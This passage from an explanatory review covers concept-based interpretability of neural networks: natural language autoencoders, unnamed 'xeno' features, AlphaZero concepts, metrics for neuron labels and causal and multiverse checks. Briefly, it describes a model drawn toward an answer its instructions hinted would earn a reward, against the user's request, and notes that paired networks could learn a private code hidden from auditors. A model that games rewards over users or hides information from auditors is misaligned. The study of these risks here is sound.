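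Training each of these two words taught the model a human concept, which is useful for control but doesn't reveal anything the model already had. The comparison is also between a trained word and an untrained prompt, so some of the gain may come from the training itself.

A third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma wrote several answers to each prompt in a set and then scored them. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word, "good<sub>M</sub>", to make Gemma produce the answers it had scored highest. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good<sub>M</sub>", Gemma wrote an effusive one. It refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>", apparently because refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. Its scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 across 50 answers of the first kind and 3.2 across 50 of the second.

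The refusal is a real discovery about what Gemma scores badly, but people made it by reading the answers and describing them in words they already had, such as "effusive" and "refusal". Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word only makes it possible to refer to a concept, and that understanding the concept takes further work. They answer the objection that a long enough description in ordinary English would do as well by arguing that people would find it hard to think or talk about houses if they had to spell out the definition every time. This is a good argument for short names, but it doesn't show that ordinary English would leave anything out.

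### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A different approach keeps ordinary English and tests the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error, so a description earns credit only for information that helps to recover the activation. They report the result as

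$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{E\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{E\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation and *h̄* is the average of all the activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so a pair of networks could in principle learn a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training the verbaliser on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, then penalising it for drifting far from their style. The descriptions therefore start with a vocabulary that comes from human writing through Claude, and the penalty keeps them close to it.

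To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited descriptions to test whether this would change the model's output. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing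 "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number.

These results show that the edited content affects what the model does, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of a description, which often contains false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

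Šekrst and Geld argue that the test is the wrong one, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does, just as a library's shelf mark can locate a book without describing its plot. They make the same argument about the reward experiment. The edit changed the model's behaviour, but the state behind it might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, any of which could have responded to the edit in the same way.

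Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide evidence on both sides. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period a book was written in, and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions brought out information that the model had but did not report well when asked.

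But better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. Every measure improved early in training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about historical period and the methods Qwen might be using on mathematics problems, even while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description could score well by repeating the original text word for word, without showing how the model interpreted it.

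They also tried rewarding true statements and penalizing false ones, with another language model as the judge. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. The judge can also check only claims about the text, while auditors are mostly interested in claims about the model's reasoning.

### Studying a feature without a name

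The last option is to postpone naming. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish identifying a representation from saying what it means, which researchers often treat as the same achievement. A researcher could know where a feature lies in the model, which inputs activate it and what increasing or removing it does, and still have no word for it. They could refer to it by a code number.

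They call a representation with no adequate human counterpart a *xeno-representation*, and set three criteria for one. Researchers must be able to find it repeatedly in different contexts. Changing it must affect the model's behaviour in a specific way, and by more than an equally large change in a random direction does. Descriptions of it must remain weak or inconsistent even though the feature itself is stable. They also advise looking for candidates in one dataset and testing them in another, to guard against chance matches.

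This removes the need for a label, but the researcher must still choose which effects to measure. If a feature changes the rhythm of the model's sentences and the researcher counts only refusals, the feature will seem to do nothing. If the candidates come from a sparse autoencoder, they also reflect its assumptions about shape and size.

Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with a counting argument. A *property* of a network's state is any way of dividing the possible states into two groups, and there are far more such divisions than descriptions. For example, a layer of ten units that are each either on or off has 1,024 states, and there are 2<sup>1,024</sup>, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, ways to divide these in two. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about 10<sup>295</sup> texts that are 200 characters long. Nearly all properties of this layer therefore have no description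 of that length.

The argument is correct but proves little about trained networks, as Pierucci and colleagues largely accept. Nearly all of those divisions are arbitrary and would be of no use to a network. There are just as many ways to divide 1,024 pebbles into two piles, and that does not show that pebbles are beyond human understanding. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model relies on properties that people cannot describe.

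### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best-known experiment on this question used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if it was both teachable and new. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it learned to choose the right moves. A direction counted as new if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did.

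Then they tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters, all of whom, according to Hewitt and colleagues, had won a world championship title of some kind. The players first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried new positions. All four improved, learning from examples without needing an established name for any concept.

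Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. Still, the study is good evidence that a machine can have useful concepts that human experts lack but can learn. It cannot show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are like this, because the researchers had discarded the ones that failed the teaching test, and the players were among the people best prepared to understand such concepts.

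### Are some concepts beyond people?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that a machine relies on but people could never understand, however good the explanation. If a model relied heavily on such concepts, interpretability would fail at its main task. They conjecture the opposite in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, people can understand most of what is important. They offer no proof, and say that neither version is precisely stated yet.

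Several facts support the optimists. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so human concepts are among the most useful regularities for them to pick up. English descriptions recover more than half the variation in a Claude model's activations. The hidden information that Bazzani and Mossing uncovered was about age, period and native language, all ordinary human categories.

Hewitt and colleagues, by contrast, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become more capable. They cite the 37th move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and they write that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it. They also cite inputs with tiny, seemingly meaningless changes that cause a model to make serious mistakes. Pierucci and colleagues add that the familiar concepts found so far are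 a biased sample. Probes need human labels, and researchers usually judge even unlabelled features by whether somebody can name them, so they would probably discard a feature that nobody could name.

That bias weakens the optimists' evidence without giving the pessimists any. Pierucci and colleagues illustrate their idea with hypothetical cases, such as a feature that responds to a broken promise, a surprising chord and a legal exception. The 20 to 40% of variation that the Claude descriptions miss is not evidence of alien concepts either. Reconstruction was still improving slowly with more training, and the missing part could include details that are easy to understand but too numerous to fit in a few paragraphs.

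A feature can be hard to describe for more ordinary reasons than being beyond human understanding. It may be one fragment of a curve, like the features for the last digit of a year, or a mixture that a different autoencoder would have separated. It may also match a familiar concept that nobody has thought to check, as vertical rails could have been for the neuron that Mu and Andreas inspected. To argue that a feature is beyond human understanding, a researcher would have to rule out these explanations and then show that experts who had studied many examples still could not predict when it would be active.

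## Checks on a concept-based conclusion

A conclusion such as "this classifier relies on colour" may reflect the words and examples that the analyst supplied rather than the model. How much the choice of concepts matters depends on the question. An analyst needs a human-defined concept to answer "Does this model use skin colour?", but one who answers "What does this model use?" from a fixed list of concepts may miss whatever the list omits.

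### Testing a stated concept or describing a model

Suppose a company screens job applicants with a language model, and a regulator asks whether race affects the results. The harm is in treating people differently by race, so the question is about race even if the model has no neuron or direction for it. The model might combine a thousand small clues that nobody could name, but if applicants of one race get lower scores than otherwise identical applicants of another, the answer is yes. A list of the model's own features wouldn't answer the regulator's question. The analyst can answer it by comparing the outputs for matched applications, without examining the activations.

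An analyst who has stated a concept also knows what to vary in a test. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) examined a classifier that predicts whether people will find a face attractive. It compared generated versions of the same faces, each with one attribute changed, and found that pale skin contributed more than any other tested attribute to the prediction "attractive". Flipping or brightening the photographs revealed almost no bias.

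The analyst still has to define the concept. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of job applications that differed in the applicant's race, gender or age, and measured how much each model's ratings changed. For all three, GPT-4o's ratings changed less than the true ratings, which were set by a known rule. But in this dataset, changing an applicant's gender could also change their education and work experience. Before reporting that a model "uses gender", an analyst should say whether that includes gender's effects through education.

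For the open question, it is safer to examine what changes the model's output before naming the concepts involved. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used a generative model to alter skin images in ways that changed a classifier's output, then asked dermatologists to describe the differences. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, summarise the results as showing that the classifiers used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A standard checklist of seven signs of melanoma includes neither of the last two. The dermatologists could still describe only differences they noticed and had words for.

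Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recommend turning any concept-based description of a network into a prediction that could fail. "The network has neurons for curves" is a weak claim because finding such neurons reveals little about whether they matter. A stronger claim is that switching off curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the loss will be larger for neurons that respond more selectively to curves. They also ask researchers to separate properties of the method from properties of the model. Many saliency methods fail this test because they produce nearly the same maps after all the network's weights are reset.

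### Would the score notice a wrong label?

A neuron's label is only as trustworthy as the score used to select it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with a neuron that fires on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet". Recall, here the share of the neuron's active pictures that contain the concept, gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". Precision, the share of the concept's pictures on which the neuron is active, gives both "dog" and "pet" a perfect score. Intersection over union, the score from Network Dissection, is the only one of the three that ranks "pet" first.

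The paper turns this into two sanity checks. The *missing labels test* deletes each of the correct concept's positive labels with a probability of one half. The *extra labels test* roughly doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs. Both changes make the labels worse, so the score should fall. A metric passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. Only five of 18 metrics passed. The table shows those five and some of the others, with results for real neurons in image and language models.

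| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F<sub>1</sub> | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
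| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the five pictures in 10,000 that show a lighthouse. If someone wrongly labels five more pictures "lighthouse", accuracy drops only from 100% to 99.95%, because the labels still match the neuron's firing on nearly every picture, while intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5.

Recall matters most in practice, because asking people whether a label fits a neuron's top examples measures only recall. Bau and colleagues had people check their automatic names this way, so the raters could have accepted names that were too general. Mixing top examples with random ones, a common compromise for language models, didn't solve the problem, as even correlation failed the extra labels test with 25 of each.

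A reliable metric must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee that it is reliable. Cosine similarity passed, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The tests also delete and add labels at random, whereas real labeling errors follow patterns, like the invisible legs in CUB. Nor do the tests check the concept vocabulary. If "hooked beak" isn't on the list, a good metric may give "bird" a low score, but it can't reveal which concept is missing.

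### Contradictions that point to a missing concept

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for signs that a list of concepts is incomplete. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. On the surface, these distances always add up to about 20,000 km, so getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. If the traveller descends from the equator until the distance to the Earth's centre has shrunk by a tenth, the distance to each pole, measured around the smaller sphere at that depth, falls from 10,000 km to 9,000 km. The traveller can't make sense of both distances shrinking without a concept of depth.

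To find such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues train a concept bottleneck model on the known concepts and a sparse autoencoder on the same activations. Let *z* be the similarity between the directions of two known concepts, and let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be their similarities to one of the autoencoder's features. The three are *frustrated* if

$$\operatorname{sign}(z)\neq\operatorname{sign}(s_1s_2).$$

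The frustration between the two concepts is the largest value of |*s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>| among the features that meet this condition. Suppose, for example, that "positive mood" and "negative mood" have a similarity *z* of −0.4, and a feature for emotional intensity has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to them. The product is positive and *z* is negative, so the frustration is 0.30.

The similarity measure used here gives more weight than the ordinary cosine does to directions that change the predictions of a separate, ordinary classifier when that classifier is undecided. In simulations of the traveller's problem, frustration was significantly higher on a round Earth than on a flat one with this measure (*p* = 0.005), but not with the ordinary cosine (*p* = 0.12). In 600 artificial datasets, frustration also made bottleneck models less accurate, although an ordinary classifier was no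 less accurate on the frustrated tasks than on those where the hidden concept agreed with the known ones.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Parisini and colleagues used positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity to detect sarcastic headlines, and three visual attributes to tell gulls from terns. In both tasks, adding the third concept to the bottleneck model reduced the frustration between the first two. Each *p*-value was 0.0488, based on ten training runs that shared much of their data. The researchers had chosen the missing concept in advance, so the tests don't show that an analyst could discover an unknown one this way.

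Frustration shows that the relation between two concepts depends on something else. It is also not a logical contradiction, since a strongly worded headline can contain both praise and insult. The score is the largest value over all the autoencoder's features, so a bigger autoencoder has more chances to produce a high score. Analysts should therefore compare scores only between models that use the same autoencoder, as Parisini and colleagues did.

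### Changing one concept and nothing else

An intervention test asks whether the output changes when the concept changes and everything correlated with it stays the same. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}=E[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-E[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

Here *I* is an image, and *do* means setting the concept rather than selecting images that already have it. If bicycles usually appear near cars, photographs with cars get higher bicycle scores on average. Editing the cars out shows whether the classifier relies on them.

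Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV scores with the effect of recolouring on a network that classified pictures of a single coloured bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Recolouring the bars had an effect of 0.00, so the network ignored colour, but the TCAV score for colour was 0.76, well above the neutral 0.5. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the network did use colour. Recolouring then had an effect of 0.58, and the TCAV score was 1.00.

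A bar's colour is easy to change, but changing most concepts requires a generative model, which may change other things too. Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with one control for each of the seven melanoma signs. Turning up the "pigmentation" control raised a separate model's score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, and its score for another sign, a blue-whitish veil, by 7.2. Only four of the seven signs were affected most by their own control. A control's effect on a melanoma classifier therefore reflects everything the control changes.

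To test whether their intervention audit could still be trusted, Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers to detect one known sign each and checked whether the audit identified it. The first attempt failed because of the labels. Veils are so rare that the quarter of images with the highest veil scores differed from the lowest quarter more in blood vessels than in veils. The "veil" classifier had apparently learned other signs, and the audit attributed its output to them. TCAV passed this test, but only because its concept examples came from the same misleading labels. Rahman and colleagues then paired images that differed in one sign and closely matched on the other six. With these pairs, the audit identified the right sign for all 16 classifiers, and TCAV for 11.

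Another check used 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels, which should have taught them nothing about melanoma. Yet 13% of the tests on these classifiers showed a significant positive effect, so significance alone is weak evidence. Classifiers trained on the real labels responded to the pigmentation control about four times as strongly as the shuffled-label ones, which is much better evidence that they use something this control changes.

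The choice of pictures matters for interventions too. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in images of faces and recorded the scores from LAION-Aesthetics, a model that rates how attractive images look. On computer-generated faces, the scores appeared to favor darker skin, with an asymmetry of −0.211. On real photographs, the asymmetry was +0.032, slightly favoring lighter skin. The main effect on real faces was that any alteration lowered the score, and changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered it by a similar amount. Without that second edit, an analyst could easily have mistaken an effect of editing for an effect of skin tone.

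For text, Toker and colleagues used interventions to grade other explanation methods. The best method ranked pairs of concept changes correctly by importance about 74% of the time. They also compared lists of the three most important concepts in three cases. The same method got all three concepts right in one case and two in each of the others, while the other methods in the comparison missed at least one every time.

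### Running every defensible analysis

Even a good test involves choices. *Multiverse analysis*, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in psychology in 2016, shows how those choices affect the results. As *One Model Many Scores* (2023) describes it, the researcher lists the reasonable options at each decision, runs the analysis for every combination and reports the full distribution. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the method to machine learning and found that claims about which training algorithm works best depended heavily on one setting, the learning rate.

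Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to interpretability, though to circuits instead of concepts. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. Mahale searched for the circuit that lets GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, work out who receives something in a sentence. Seven choices, with every option taken from published code, gave 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement about its size and the layers it mainly used. If *n*<sub>c</sub> of *N* analyses lead to statement *c*, the chance that two of them disagree is

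$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The result was 73%. The analyses most often placed the behaviour in the early layers (41%), followed by the late layers (28%).

Some of this disagreement came from the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method therefore finds something real in the model, but one analysis does not reliably show what it is. The study covers one small model and one task, so the figures may not apply to others.

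A similar study of concepts would vary the vocabulary, probe dataset, layer and segmentation. Ramaswamy and colleagues' comparison of ADE20k and Pascal is a very small version, with two options for one choice. But *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues for including only analyses that somebody would defend. It re-examines three well-known multiverse studies, one of which had unstable results because it included analyses that did not meet this standard. Similarly, using kitchen equipment concepts to explain a bird classifier would add disagreement without revealing anything about the classifier.

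### What each check costs and can miss

| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing and extra labels | Recalculating scores, with no new labels or training | Systematic label errors, and concepts that are not on the list |
| Concept frustration | Training a bottleneck model, a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary classifier | A missing concept that fits the known relations, or that the autoencoder did not learn |
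| Intervention | A way to edit inputs, plus control classifiers | Side effects that nobody measures, and concepts that nobody thought to edit |
| Multiverse analysis | One run for every combination of choices | Any error that all the combinations share |

Interventions can require the most new work. Rahman and colleagues trained or tested 70 classifiers in addition to their image generator. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of choices, so five vocabularies, four datasets, six layers and ten random seeds already require 1,200 runs. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) proposes running a sample of the combinations first, to estimate early which decisions matter.

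### A kitchen classifier with two vocabularies and two datasets

All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst wants to know what a scene classifier uses to recognise kitchens. The analyst has two concept vocabularies, one of objects and one of objects and materials, and two probe datasets, one from property advertisements and one from family albums. For each of the four combinations, the analyst fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's kitchen score from the labelled concepts. Both vocabularies predict the score much better than random words do, and all the concepts are easy to learn.

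| Concept | Objects, adverts | Objects, albums | Objects and materials, adverts | Objects and materials, albums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Steel | Not listed | Not listed | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Sink | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Person | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The analyst then edits photographs from both datasets. Replacing an oven with a cupboard of the same colour and material lowers the kitchen score by 6 percentage points. Painting steel surfaces white lowers it by 11 points. Removing people lowers it by 0.4 points, and altering an equally large patch of wall lowers it by 0.5. The results are similar in both datasets.

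The conclusion that ovens raise the kitchen score is well supported, because the weight is positive in all four analyses and the edit has a clear effect. The same result for people appears only with the family albums, and removing people changes the score no more than altering a wall does, so the conclusion that people raise the score should be rejected. The albums probably contain many pictures of people cooking.

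"Ovens matter most" holds in three of the four analyses, so two analyses drawn at random would disagree half the time. A majority vote would accept the statement, but the edits contradict it. Agreement between analyses is weak evidence when they omit the same relevant concept. Two of the three supporting analyses did not include steel, so they attributed some of the effect of shininess to ovens.

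The analyst could report the findings like this: "Ovens and steel surfaces both raise the kitchen score. Steel had the larger effect in edited photographs from adverts and family albums. The presence of people predicted the score only in the albums, and removing them had no measurable effect. We did not test room layout, lighting or any material except steel." The report should also include both word lists, all four sets of weights and examples of the edited photographs, so that readers can check whether painting the steel white changed anything else.
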